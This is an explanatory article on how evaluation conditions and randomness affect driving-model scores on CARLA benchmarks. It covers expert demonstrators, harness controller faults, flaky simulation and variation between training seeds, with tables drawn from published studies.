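Most of these models learn by imitating an expert, a driving program with privileged information. The two common experts on Bench2Drive are Think2Drive, which learned by trial and error in simulation and produced the benchmark's own training set, and PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner. UniAD and VAD learned from Think2Drive, while SimLingo and TransFuser++ learned from PDM-Lite. Zimmerlin and colleagues report a success rate of 67.27% for TransFuser++, twice that of the next-best model in their table, and attribute part of the lead to the expert.

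An expert's own score isn't enough to judge how well models will learn from it. The expert PDM-Lite originally slowed early for pedestrians about to step out from behind parked cars, when the learner's camera barely showed them. Zimmerlin and colleagues adjusted it to brake later and harder, stopping about four metres from a pedestrian in plain view. Models trained on the new drives hit pedestrians about a quarter as often, probably because the images now clearly showed the pedestrian when the expert braked. The expert's own rate of hitting pedestrians didn't change.

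*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) studied this gap between expert and learner more systematically. Part of the gap comes from visibility, since an expert may brake for a car that the learner's sensors can't detect. Another part comes from uncertainty, since PDM-Lite has the exact speed of every vehicle and can safely leave small margins, but a learner that copies those margins from camera images will sometimes misjudge them.

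They changed PDM-Lite to ignore road users outside the learner's camera view and to slow down at night and in heavy rain. When turning across traffic, it also treated oncoming vehicles as larger than they were, which left more room for error. They then collected a dataset of the same size from the same places and retrained the same version of TransFuser++. Its driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on Longest6 v2, a newer version of that benchmark, and from 83.6 to 84.9 on Bench2Drive. The expert's score on Longest6 v2 was 73 before and after the changes. The type of expert and the amount of data also stayed the same, so reporting only those two details would not explain the 11.6-point gain on Longest6 v2.

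The consistency of the demonstrations may matter too. The CLAP-AD paper compares the two experts over three repetitions of one emergency-braking scenario. PDM-Lite drove at the same speeds each time, while Think2Drive's speed varied between repetitions, with an average standard deviation of 3 metres per second. The paper's speed-selection method, also called CLAP-AD, raised the Bench2Drive scores of UniAD by 28.5 points and VAD by 32.7, but lowered the score of TFv6, the newest TransFuser, by 2.4.

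The CLAP-AD paper attributes the difference in gains to the experts the models had learned from. UniAD and VAD had learned from Think2Drive, whose speeds are noisy, and TFv6 from a consistent rule-based expert related to PDM-Lite. This explanation is plausible but unproven. TFv6 already scored 94.7, so it had little room to improve, and it also has a different network and uses lidar. CLAP-AD also uses its own controller, which may account for some of the gains on the older models. Training UniAD on the rule-based expert's drives and then adding CLAP-AD would be a cleaner test.

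The amount of training data can also change a model's rank. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that its model, BevAD, scored 80.63 on Bench2Drive when trained on the routes used for SimLingo, and 88.11 when additional routes were included. HiP-AD scored 86.77, so BevAD ranks above it only with the additional routes.

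Developers can weight the same recordings differently during training. TransFuser++ originally gave less weight to common target speeds so that rare ones would have more influence. The most common target speed was zero, so this reduced the weight of many scenes where the car waits at a red light, but also of scenes where it stops for a pedestrian. When Zimmerlin and colleagues removed the weights, the driving score on a set of 400 short routes rose from 82 to 85.

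### Sensors and simulator state

A model can't react to what its sensors don't detect. TransFuser++ has no rear camera, and its lidar can't tell whether a vehicle approaching from behind is an ambulance. Yielding to an emergency vehicle is one of Bench2Drive's 44 situations, so this gap can make the model fail up to five of the 220 routes, lowering its success rate by up to 2.3 points.

Extra sensors had a larger effect on longer routes. Adding lidar to a small camera-only version of TFv6 raised its score from 91.6 to 94.7 on Bench2Drive and from 43 to 52 on Longest6 v2, which has longer routes. A camera-only competitor with an equally good planner would therefore be at a nine-point disadvantage on Longest6 v2.

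Privileged models avoid perception errors. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) lists them separately from sensor-based models. Its model, which receives the exact positions of nearby objects, scored 28.6 on CARLA's long validation routes, about twice the 14.65 of the sensor-based TFv6. On Bench2Drive, however, it scored 92.4, below the best TFv6 score of 95.2. The size of the advantage from privileged information is therefore unknown, and subtracting a fixed number of points can't correct for it.

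### Towns, traffic and simulator version

The long validation routes are in CARLA's Town13, and the recommended procedure is to exclude that town from the training data. Some papers report results both with and without Town13 in the training data. The scores below are normalized driving scores, a variant of the driving score designed for long routes.

| Model | Trained with Town13 | Trained without Town13 |
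|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | 4.94 | 2.12 |
| TFv6 | 14.65 | 4.04 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 28.6 | 13.4 |

All three models lose more than half their score when the town is new to them. TFv6 is clearly better than TransFuser++ when both are trained with Town13 or both without it, but TransFuser++ trained with Town13 would beat TFv6 trained without it. Unfamiliarity with the town may not explain the whole drop. Town13 made up almost 40% of PlanT 2.0's training data, and Gerstenecker and colleagues replaced it with repeated material from other towns, so the training data also became less varied.

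The frequent set-up errors listed in *Common Mistakes in Benchmarking Autonomous Driving* include training on validation towns, leaving out the dangerous scenarios and failing to set the prescribed traffic density. Density affects the score because every vehicle is another chance to collide. Suppose a model hits 2% of the vehicles it meets, each collision multiplies its score by 0.60, and it always finishes the route. Its expected driving score after meeting $n$ vehicles is 100 × 0.992ⁿ, which is 92 for ten vehicles and 67 for fifty, even though the model drives equally well in both cases.

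The simulator version and the rules that come with it can matter even more. TransFuser++ scored 69 on the original Longest6, but a later version of it scored about 23 on Longest6 v2. Longest6 v2 uses a newer version of CARLA and a newer scoring protocol, and the original benchmark doesn't penalize running stop signs. The later model also had different training data, so the drop of about 46 points has several causes. A new model that scored 40 on Longest6 v2 would beat the later TransFuser++ by about 17 points, but it would look much worse if it were compared with the original score of 69.

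Matching conditions requires the right evaluation code as well as the right version of CARLA. According to LEAD's *FAQ*, each benchmark needs its own modified copy of that code.

### Model size and computing

A larger network may improve a model's score, but the size of the gain depends on the model and the test. Replacing TFv6's image network with a larger one raised its score from 57 to 62 on Longest6 v2 and from 94.7 to 95.2 on Bench2Drive. A similar replacement in TransFuser++ made no difference on the 400 short routes used by Zimmerlin and colleagues.

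The effect of more data is easy to confuse with the effect of longer training. When Jaeger and colleagues tripled their dataset, they kept the number of passes through it the same, so the network also trained three times as long. Their six-point gain is the combined effect of more data and more training. To test whether half the recordings were redundant, Zimmerlin and colleagues removed 49% of the frames, mostly ones in which the expert's speed and path had barely changed, and doubled the number of passes to keep the amount of training similar. The score on the official leaderboard rose from 5.2 to 5.6. Scores for identical submissions can differ by more than a point, so the result is evidence that the filter did little harm, but not that it helped.

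Combining several networks also takes more computing. An ensemble of three TransFuser++ networks scored 86 on the short routes, compared with 85 for a single network. The ensemble requires three times as much training and has to run all three networks in the car.

### Two faults in Bench2Drive's evaluation harness

Identical test code can still treat models unequally. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found two examples in Bench2Drive's harness, both related to the route signal.

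The first fault lets the default controller override the model's steering. The controller calculates one steering angle toward a point about four metres along the model's planned path, and another toward the route's target point. If the angle to the target point is smaller, or the tracking error is large, the controller steers by the target point instead of the planned path. Its designers wanted to reduce jitter on straight roads and help with sudden turns. In some scenarios, however, the controller overrides the model in more than half of the frames.

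The controller's fault can hide a model's mistakes or block correct manoeuvres. Suppose a model drifts and its path would require steering 15 degrees toward the kerb, while the target point is 2 degrees off. The controller steers only 2 degrees. If the model plans a 15-degree swerve around a parked car and the target point lies straight ahead, the controller suppresses the swerve.

The second fault is that the target point is placed differently at test time than in training. In UniAD's training data, it was usually about 5 metres ahead and moved smoothly as the car drove. At test time, the harness uses a much sparser list of route points. For UniAD, the median distance to the target point was 64.6 metres, and in 13.7% of frames the point was behind the car. For VAD, the median distance was 16.6 metres.

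The harness reads the navigation command from the same route point, so commands can change in the wrong place. A car might receive "turn right" too early, begin to turn, and then receive "straight" at the junction. That combination never appears in the model's training data.

To fix this, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues wrote a route planner that moves steadily along the full list of points and picks the first one at least 4.06 metres away. They took this distance from the training data and didn't tune it to improve the driving score. They tested both corrections on the ten Dev10 routes:

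| Test conditions | UniAD driving score | VAD driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Default harness | 53.42 | 52.37 |
| Model's own steering | 19.76 | 52.49 |
| Model's own steering and corrected target points | 26.06 | 59.32 |

UniAD's average score fell by 34 points after the first correction. That is a total of 337 points over ten routes, more than three perfect drives, so one or two unlucky routes can't explain it. It is less certain that the second correction helped VAD. VAD's average score rose by 6.8 points, a total of 68 points, which is less than one perfect drive, and its success rate stayed at 30%. Some of VAD's target points were also still far away with the new planner, mostly when the car had already strayed from its route.

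Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also ran both models on all 220 routes with both corrections. UniAD scored 37.58 and VAD 46.18, compared with published scores of 45.81 and 42.35 under the default harness. VAD moved ahead of UniAD, but UniAD lost only about 8 points, down from 27 on Dev10's ten routes, so Dev10 probably exaggerates the effect on the full benchmark. Some of the difference from the published scores could also be due to chance, because those scores come from separate runs by another team.

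The steering fault doesn't affect every entry on Bench2Drive. Of the eight models in the study, only UniAD and VAD use the default controller. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues didn't check whether the other six receive unfamiliar target points.

UniAD's score of 53.42 is valid for the network and the default controller together, but it is misleading as a measure of the network's planning because the controller did much of the steering.

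### Comparing systems and comparing components

To find out which complete system drives better, researchers need to use the same test and the same rules about what a system may use. Developers can choose their own data, sensors and networks within those rules. To find out which component caused a gain, researchers also need a matched control that keeps all of those choices the same except for the component being tested.

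| Condition | Which system drives better? | Which component caused the gain? |
|---|---|---|
| Routes, traffic, simulator version, scoring | same | same |
| Training towns | same rule on which are allowed | same |
| Access to a map or simulator state | same, or separate rankings | same |
| Route signal | same information on offer | same |
| Training data and expert | may differ, if reported | same |
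| Sensors | may differ, if reported | same |
| Controller | may differ, if part of the system | same |
| Model size and computing | may differ, if reported | same |

Shared evaluation seeds help with both questions if the simulator supports them. If the buyer has a fixed budget for sensors or computing, those must also be equal in the first column.

BevAD, the driving model from Holtz and colleagues, compresses its map of the scene before planning. In a matched comparison, compressing the map and masking out its far sides raised the driving score from 66.86 to 82.62, which is strong evidence that these two steps help BevAD. Its 34.8-point lead over UniAD is evidence only about the complete systems, because UniAD learned from a different expert, although Holtz and colleagues also cite the lead as a sign that BevAD's components are effective.

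The best version of TFv6 scores 62 on Longest6 v2, about 39 points above the TransFuser++ model that Nguyen and colleagues started from. In their controlled experiments, the new expert added 11.5 points and changes to how the network receives its target points added 8.1, which together account for half of the gain. The other 20 points came after they increased the training data from 40 to 73 hours and changed the sensors, and the experiments don't fully separate those effects.

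Keeping the rest of the system the same can be difficult when the components being compared need different supporting parts. A planner that outputs waypoints can't use a controller designed for a path and a speed. Holtz and colleagues solved this by fitting a curve through the waypoints and reading the path and speed from it, so one set of controller settings worked for both kinds of planner.

A component can also help one system and harm another. Giving TransFuser++ two target points instead of one lowered its score on the 400 short routes from 85 to 82, although this was a single result. TFv6 processes target points differently, and giving it three raised its Bench2Drive score from 87.3 to 89.3. CLAP-AD's speed-scoring method lowered UniAD's Dev10 score from 45.1 to 40.5 with UniAD's original planning network, but raised it to 59.4 with a network designed for the method.

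The amount of training data can reverse a result in the same way. Holtz and colleagues compared a planner that outputs a single best estimate with a diffusion planner, which starts from random noise and refines it into a plan. With little data, the single-estimate planner had a slightly higher success rate. Beyond about 8,000 training scenes, the single-estimate planner improved more slowly, while the diffusion planner kept improving and clearly overtook it. Although both planners had the same data at each dataset size, a test at only one size could have favoured either of them.

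## Why does the same trained model score differently when it is run again?

The same model can get different scores in two runs even if they match in every condition discussed so far. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, ran one version of a CARLA scenario five times with the same evaluation seed, twice from an identical command. The five runs had two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The drives matched exactly until a collision, then diverged.

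A simulator is deterministic if the same starting state and inputs always produce the same drive. Fixing the random seed alone doesn't guarantee this, because the seed controls only random choices, and some differences come from how the computer runs the simulation.

### How identical settings produce different drives

The length of each simulation step may vary. CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step* explains that, by default, the simulated time in each step equals the real time the computer needed to calculate it. A car travelling at 10 metres per second therefore moves 0.5 metres in a step that takes 0.05 seconds to calculate, but 0.8 metres if another program slows the computer and the step takes 0.08 seconds.

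The timing between the model and the simulator can vary too. In CARLA's default asynchronous mode, the simulator doesn't wait for the model's output. If the model needs 0.10 seconds to plan in one run and 0.15 in the next, a car travelling at 10 m/s starts braking half a metre later. Synchronous mode prevents this by making the simulator wait for a signal before each step. But timing can also vary within the driving software. Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Motion Control*, simulated a race car whose driving software consists of modules that run without waiting for one another. With such a design, if one module takes slightly longer in one run than in another, the next module may work with older data.

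Thread scheduling is another source of variation. A simulator splits its work into threads, and the operating system decides when each one runs. If two simulated cars are heading for the same gap, the car whose thread runs first may get it. In 2020, CARLA added a deterministic option to its Traffic Manager, the component that drives the surrounding vehicles. This option avoids the problem by sorting the vehicles by ID number.

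The order of calculations also matters because computers round their results. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, point out that the same operations in the same order always produce the same rounding error. Results can vary between runs when a graphics processor (GPU) divides a calculation among many cores and combines the parts in a different order each time.

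Driving models often run on GPUs too. Chance and colleagues recommend treating the model as a separate possible source of variation and making sure it is deterministic.

Collisions magnify existing differences between runs, because a car hit at a slightly different angle or moment can end up somewhere else. In 2018, CARLA's developers described two runs with the same seeds on the same machine. At first the camera images differed only in a few spots, where surface textures had loaded at different times. After about 20 seconds, one pedestrian crashed into another, which made the car wait longer and changed the rest of the drive.

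### When a few centimetres change the score

Most small deviations have no effect on the score. A car that passes a parked vehicle with 50 centimetres to spare can drift by three centimetres and still get full marks. But a collision either happens or doesn't, so a small deviation can lower the score by many points if the car was already close to colliding.

Suppose the car's clearance from a parked vehicle varies between runs, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres. The car touches the vehicle in about 5% of runs if its average clearance is 5 centimetres, and in about 37% if the average is 1 centimetre. If it always finishes the route and makes no other mistake, each run scores either 100 without contact or 60 with it. At an average clearance of 1 centimetre, the expected score for the route is about 85, with a standard deviation of about 19 points.

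*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) gives an example from CARLA. In one run, a car came up behind a bicycle and narrowly avoided it. In another run of the same test, it hit the bicycle. Both drives look realistic, so nobody watching only one would suspect a fault in the simulator.

### The T-junction experiment

Chance and colleagues measured how much the positions of CARLA's road users vary when an identical test is repeated. In their six tests at a T-junction, cars and pedestrians followed pre-programmed paths and either met without contact or collided. The tests used no driving model, so any variation came from the simulator and the computer running it. They repeated each test 1,000 times in synchronous mode with a fixed time step of 0.05 seconds. They also ran other software alongside CARLA to load the processor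 and GPU by up to 95%.

The researchers calculated the standard deviation of each road user's position across the repeats at every moment of a test, and reported the largest value. They accepted deviations of up to 1 centimetre, which they considered precise enough to tell a collision from a near miss.

| Test | Largest deviation, all data | Largest deviation before any collision, with load up to 75% |
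|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, one car hits the pedestrian | 59 cm | practically zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | practically zero | practically zero |

The largest deviation, 59 centimetres, is a standard deviation, so some individual runs were further from the average. Every test stayed within 1 centimetre when the machine load was no more than 75% and data from after a collision was excluded. Tests without a collision exceeded this limit only at higher loads, but tests in which a car hit something exceeded it at every load after the impact. A car that wasn't involved in the collision also began to deviate about five seconds after the other car hit the pedestrian.

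Large deviations can also be rare. In preliminary tests, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three were off by more than about 10 centimetres. Someone who did only ten runs would have a 97% chance of seeing no such deviation and might conclude that the simulator was deterministic.

These figures come from one computer and an old version of CARLA, so the 75% limit may not apply elsewhere. The experiment also leaves out an important feedback loop. A driving model reacts to what it sees, and other cars react to the model, so small differences can grow even without a collision.

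### How often test results change

Software engineers call a test flaky if its result changes when they rerun it without changing anything. Amini and colleagues measured flakiness in five combinations of simulator and driving system. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin used TransFuser++ in CARLA and a small neural network in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, for two further studies, *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (2025) and *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). All three studies ran every test ten times.

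| Study | Simulator and driving system | Tests | Flaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amini and colleagues | CARLA, built-in autopilot | 1,000 | 16% |
| | CARLA, Pylot | 1,000 | 6% |
| | CARLA, TransFuser | 100 | 40% |
| | BeamNG, built-in autopilot | 1,000 | 74% |
| | BeamNG, built-in autopilot, lane keeping only | 1,000 | 1% |
| Osikowicz and colleagues, 2025 | CARLA, TransFuser++ | 128 | 31.3% |
| | MetaDrive, small network | 200 | 0% |
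| Osikowicz and colleagues, 2026 | CARLA, TransFuser++ | 220 | 43.6% |
| | MetaDrive, small network | 1,000 | 0.3% |

Amini and colleagues counted a test as flaky if the car met a requirement in some runs and failed it in others. They checked up to four requirements separately: staying in the lane, keeping clear of vehicles, keeping clear of fixed objects and reaching the destination. The table shows only the highest rate for each combination, so the percentages don't all refer to the same requirement. TransFuser's 40%, for example, is for lane keeping, while its rate for keeping clear of vehicles was 4%.

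They found this much flakiness even though they had used synchronous mode, fixed the available random seeds and switched on CARLA's deterministic traffic. They watched videos of 40 flaky tests to see what was changing. Only one showed something physically impossible, a street that vanished from under the car. In 11, a vehicle became unstable, for example by suddenly spinning. The other 28 varied in ordinary ways, such as a car hitting another vehicle in some runs but not others. Deleting runs that look broken would therefore remove little of the randomness.

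Amini and colleagues didn't establish the causes. They found no randomness in the networks of Pylot and TransFuser themselves, and suspect the timing between model and simulator and the random noise that CARLA adds to camera images. On lane keeping, 40% of TransFuser's tests were flaky, compared with about 1% of Pylot's. Pylot consists of separate modules with a conventional controller at the end, which may smooth out small errors that TransFuser's single network passes on. If so, the amount of variation depends on the model as well as the simulator, and researchers can't assume that a new model will vary as little as an older one.

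The road and traffic also affect how much results vary between runs. The two BeamNG rows use the same simulator and autopilot, but 67% of the tests on a town map with other traffic were flaky even when judged on lane keeping alone, compared with 1% on an empty single-lane road.

Osikowicz and colleagues defined flakiness more broadly. They counted the infractions of each type in every run and called a test flaky if any count differed among the ten runs. A route with one collision in some runs and two in others is flaky by this definition, even though the car fails it every time.

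The 2025 study split CARLA's official long routes into 128 segments, of which 40 were flaky. At one four-way stop, TransFuser++'s encounter with a red car ended in four different ways across repeated runs: the two cars blocked each other, TransFuser++ got through safely, it hit the red car, or it got stuck and then hit both the red car and a motorcycle.

Results on the least consistent segment varied for a different reason, a bug in CARLA. The car drove through a street barrier in every run, but CARLA reported anywhere from zero to five collisions. Each reported collision multiplies the score by 0.65, so a completed route would score 100 with none and about 12 with five, even though the drives seem to be the same.

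The 2026 study is more directly relevant to published comparisons because it used Bench2Drive's 220 routes and a newer version of CARLA. Infraction counts changed between runs on 96 routes, and 46 of those had three or more different outcomes. On one motorway route, a car to the right cut in front of TransFuser++. In one run, the other car had already pulled ahead, and the severe crash ended the drive. In another, the other car was still slightly behind, and TransFuser++ recovered from a milder collision and finished the route. If the severe crash happened 40% of the way along the route, the two drives would score 24 and 60.

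The 43.6% figure probably overstates how many Bench2Drive scores change. Infractions for driving much slower than nearby traffic varied most in number, but Bench2Drive leaves them out of its driving score. Collisions with vehicles varied second most and do affect the score. A known fault in this version's collision detection may account for some of that variation.

Osikowicz and colleagues also compared the sensor data and driving commands from pairs of runs, step by step. All 220 routes showed some difference, and on 217 it appeared within the first three sets of sensor readings. Most of the randomness therefore enters while CARLA is setting up the scene, before the car moves.

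The reported similarity between two CARLA runs falls below 10% within 12 seconds, but this makes the runs seem more different than they are. The measure multiplies the similarities of all the individual readings and commands, about 480 in 12 seconds. Even if each pair were 99.5% similar, the product would be about 9%. The flakiness rate is a better guide to the practical effect, and 124 of the 220 routes had the same infraction counts in all ten runs.

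MetaDrive's results were almost perfectly repeatable, but its scenes contain no pedestrians and few fixed objects, and its driving model was a much simpler network. So the difference in repeatability between the two simulators can't be attributed to their software alone.

Bulat and colleagues also found that repeated runs of a simulated warehouse robot in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim were bit-for-bit identical. Simulation is therefore not inherently random, even with detailed physics. Their warehouse is an easier case than a busy street, since it has no traffic and its obstacles don't move. They also used a single version of the simulator on one type of GPU.

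### How far benchmark scores move

Averaging over many routes cancels much of this variation, because lucky and unlucky routes partly offset each other. LEAD's developers give the following typical differences between runs of the same trained model:

| Benchmark | Typical variation in driving score |
|---|---|
| Bench2Drive | 1 to 2 points |
| Longest6 v2 | 5 to 7 points |
| Town13 | about 1 point |

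These are rough estimates from experience, and LEAD warns that the variation depends on the system. LEAD doesn't define "typical", so the figures could be standard deviations or the usual gap between two runs.

The number of routes explains part of the difference between benchmarks. If $k$ of a benchmark's $n$ routes vary independently, each with a standard deviation of $s$ points, and the others never change, the standard deviation of the overall score is

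$$\frac{s\sqrt{k}}{n}$$

If the scores on 96 of Bench2Drive's 220 routes each have a standard deviation of 20 points, the overall score has a standard deviation of 20 × √96/220, or 0.9 points. Longest6 has only 36 routes, according to *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025). Its routes average 1.5 kilometres, about ten times the length of a Bench2Drive route, and have dense traffic, so a car has many more chances to collide or narrowly avoid a collision. If the score on each Longest6 route has a standard deviation of 30 points, the overall score has a standard deviation of 5 points.

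Town13's scores vary little between runs because its routes are so long and difficult that most scores are close to zero. That small variation doesn't mean the results are precise. TFv6's normalized driving score there is about 4 when Town13 is excluded from training, so a change of one point would be a quarter of the score.

BridgeDrive's 0.1-point lead over HiP-AD on Bench2Drive is at most a tenth of the typical variation between runs. Even TFv6's improvement with a larger image network, from 57 to 62 on Longest6 v2, would not be unusual as a difference between two single runs of the same model. The improvement would be stronger evidence that the larger network helps if both scores were averages of several runs, since averages vary less.

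### Reducing the variation

Repeatable runs in CARLA require at least synchronous mode and a fixed time step. CARLA's *What better way to round off the year than with the release* (2020) states that deterministic traffic is impossible in asynchronous mode. The step must also be short enough for the physics engine. By default, CARLA divides each step into at most ten physics substeps of 0.01 seconds each, so a step of 0.05 seconds works but one of 0.2 seconds is too long.

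Seeds should cover everything that draws random numbers, including traffic, pedestrians, weather and sensor noise. Keeping the software version and hardware the same removes further differences. A light machine load also helps, so running several simulators on one computer to save time may make the results less repeatable. Chance and colleagues gave CARLA priority over other programs, which reduced the variation under load but didn't eliminate it. Tying CARLA to a single processor core gave an improvement of only 2%.

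Restarting the simulator prevents one route from affecting the next. *DriveHierarchy* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, restarts CARLA for every scenario. Osikowicz and colleagues (2025) found that MetaDrive became fully deterministic only after they explicitly reset its environment before each test. But a restart can't remove differences that arise while CARLA sets up a scene. Restarting also takes time, and LEAD's developers report that roughly one in ten attempts to start CARLA fails.

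Chance and colleagues suggest ending a test at the first collision, since positions become unreliable after that. This works for checking whether a car crashes, but it would change the driving score, which depends on how much of the route the car completes afterwards. Success rate is already unaffected by anything after the first offence. The two outcomes in the test by Bulat and colleagues differ by 21.5 points in driving score, but both would count as failures because each includes a collision.

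Repeated runs are still necessary after these precautions. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking a simulator before the main experiment by running at least 30 scenarios ten times each, which takes at least 25 hours at five minutes per run. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a single run whether a test is flaky, with F1 scores between 0.82 and 0.96. But training them required tests that had each been run ten times, and the classifiers may not work for another simulator or driving model.

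### Why one run with a fixed seed is not enough

In CARLA, a fixed seed doesn't reproduce the same drive, so a single run gives only one of several possible scores. Publishing the seed doesn't tell readers whether that score was lucky. Bulat and colleagues therefore treat every run as a separate sample. They test each version of a scenario with three traffic seeds, pool the runs and report how uncertain the result is.

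A perfectly deterministic simulator would let other researchers reproduce a score exactly and make faults easier to find, but the score would still describe only one set of traffic conditions. If a car misses a cyclist by two centimetres, it will miss by the same distance in every exact repeat. A different seed might put the cyclist slightly further to the left, where the car would hit them.

A shared seed doesn't guarantee that two models face the same traffic. They may start in the same scene, but if one brakes earlier, the cars behind it brake too, and the two models soon face different situations.

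Running a model several times with different evaluation seeds samples both the simulator's own randomness and the variety of traffic. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, for example, runs each trained model nine times. The average of the nine runs is a much better estimate of that model's score than any single run, although retraining the model with a new seed could still change the score.

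## How much of a result depends on the training run?

Testing one trained model repeatedly does not show how much higher or lower a retrained copy would score. This matters because most papers claim that a method, such as a new network design or a new kind of training data, is better, and other people who use the method will train their own models.

### Why similar losses can hide different driving

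Imitation training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the expert's. A different seed leads to different final weights, and many sets of weights fit the recordings about equally well. Developers check the fit with the validation loss, the same measure computed on recordings kept out of training.

The validation loss is an average over mostly easy frames. Suppose 50 of 10,000 validation frames require hard braking. A model with an error of 0.1 on every frame has a loss of 0.100. A second model has the same error on the easy frames but brakes too weakly on the other 50, where its error is 0.5, so its loss is 0.102. The losses differ by only 2%, but the second model may hit every car that stops suddenly in front of it.

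Two models that agree on recordings of the expert's driving can react differently in positions the expert never reached, and in a closed-loop test their paths then diverge further.

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) gives another reason why the order of the examples matters. The standard training algorithm assumes that examples are independent, but frames from the same drive are closely related. The paper compares two copies of its model, CILRS, that differed only in the training seed. The seed changed the model's driving style as well as its score. One copy used more throttle and often ran into the back of other vehicles. The other crashed less and finished more routes, but it tended to stop for no reason and ran out of time more often.

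### The evidence from CARLA

CILRS turns one camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command directly into steering, throttle and brake. Codevilla and colleagues tested it on NoCrash, their CARLA benchmark, where a drive fails if the car has a significant collision or runs out of time. They trained the model twelve times and report that its success rate can change by up to 42% in dense traffic. They call this figure a variance but give it in percent, so it is safer to use it for comparisons than as an exact spread. When the image network was pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the figure fell from 23% to 4% on empty roads but only from 42% to 38% in dense traffic. Variation between training runs therefore still matters even when they start from the same image network.

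In *Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving*, Behl, Chitta and colleagues (2020) trained CILRS with five seeds on one fixed dataset. They did the same with a hybrid model, which first reduces the camera image to six classes, such as road, vehicle and pedestrian. The table shows success rates in an unfamiliar town and weather.

| Traffic | CILRS: mean (range) | Standard deviation | Hybrid: mean (range) | Standard deviation |
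|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 30.4% (24–40) | 6.2 | 69.6% (64–72) | 3.6 |
| Dense | 5.6% (0–18) | 7.1 | 24.8% (18–34) | 6.3 |
| Average, including empty roads | 25.6% (17–34) | 6.2 | 58.0% (55–61) | 2.8 |

The best CILRS seed had twice the average success rate of the worst. The hybrid model's 32-point lead is far larger than either model's spread, so it would have appeared with any pair of seeds. One training run would not have been enough to judge a method that added five points to CILRS. The hybrid model's average varied less than half as much across seeds as that of CILRS, although in dense traffic its standard deviation was almost as large.

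Behl and colleagues call the training seed the primary cause of variation and the simulator's randomness a secondary one. They criticise the usual practice of running a single trained model several times and reporting only the spread of those runs. When they ran the best published CILRS model three times, it succeeded on 71 ± 2% of drives on empty roads, 59 ± 4% in regular traffic and 31 ± 3% in dense traffic. Five models they trained with the published code averaged 41%, 30% and 6%. The original training data was never released, which may explain part of the gap, but nobody could have predicted from a spread of two to four points that retraining might lower success rates by 25 to 30 points.

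Training each model only once can also hide a real gain. *Exploring Data Aggregation in Policy Learning for Vision-based Urban Autonomous Driving* improved CILRS by letting it drive, finding the moments when its braking differed most from the expert's, and adding the expert's actions at those moments to the training data. In dense traffic in a new town and new weather, three runs of one trained model per method gave 26 ± 2% for the baseline and 25 ± 1% for the new method. Over five training seeds, the baseline averaged 14.6 ± 3.4% and the new method 27.0 ± 0.9%, a gain of 12 points. The baseline model in the first comparison was more than three standard deviations above the average of the retrained ones, so it was probably unusually good or specially selected. The *Supplementary Material for Exploring Data Aggregation in Policy Learning* (2020) notes that most NoCrash results come from a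 method's best seed.

The supplement also describes how averaging can hide unstable training. When the team averaged each model's success rate over ten kinds of weather, the baseline and a method called DAgger had similar standard deviations between seeds, 3.4 and 3.6 points. Within individual kinds of weather, DAgger varied much more. A model trained with one seed could do badly in rain but well at sunset, and these differences partly cancelled out in the average.

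The evidence for TransFuser is less clear. In *On the Choice of Data for Efficient Training and Validation*, Klingner, Müller and colleagues (2022) trained it twice on the same images for 50 epochs, or passes through the data. The final models had driving scores of 26.3 and 17.5 on ten long routes in an unseen town. Each score appears to come from a single test run. Repeated tests of the paper's models varied with standard deviations of 3 to 5 points, so variation between simulator runs may have caused much of the 8.8-point gap.

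Klingner and colleagues' stronger finding is that the driving score also changed greatly within a single training run. They tested the model after every fifth epoch, and its score moved between about 5 and 35 without settling. By comparison, ten tests of one unchanging model with a standard deviation of 5 points would typically cover a range of about 15 points. The validation loss correlated poorly with the driving scores. *Common Mistakes in Benchmarking Autonomous Driving*, by the developers of the carla_garage repository, describes the same experience.

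The choice of checkpoint, a saved copy of the network's weights, therefore affects the comparison too:

| How the checkpoint was chosen | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| Last epoch | 26.3 | 17.5 |
| Lowest validation loss | 16.9 | 19.8 |
| Best driving on 12 separate long routes | 26.3 | 28.9 |

The first seed looks better under one rule and worse under the other two. If researchers use the last epoch for a baseline and the best-driving epoch for their own model, they can report a gain of several points without having improved on the baseline. They need to choose one rule in advance and apply it to every model.

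*Common Mistakes in Benchmarking Autonomous Driving* recommends at least three evaluations as standard practice, and sometimes several training seeds as well. On the LAV benchmark, a set of CARLA routes, the carla_garage developers had to train each model with three seeds and evaluate each trained model three times, because chance heavily influenced their results with fewer runs. They also report that single-seed evaluations have become more common again in recent conference papers.

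### An accidental replication in MetaDrive

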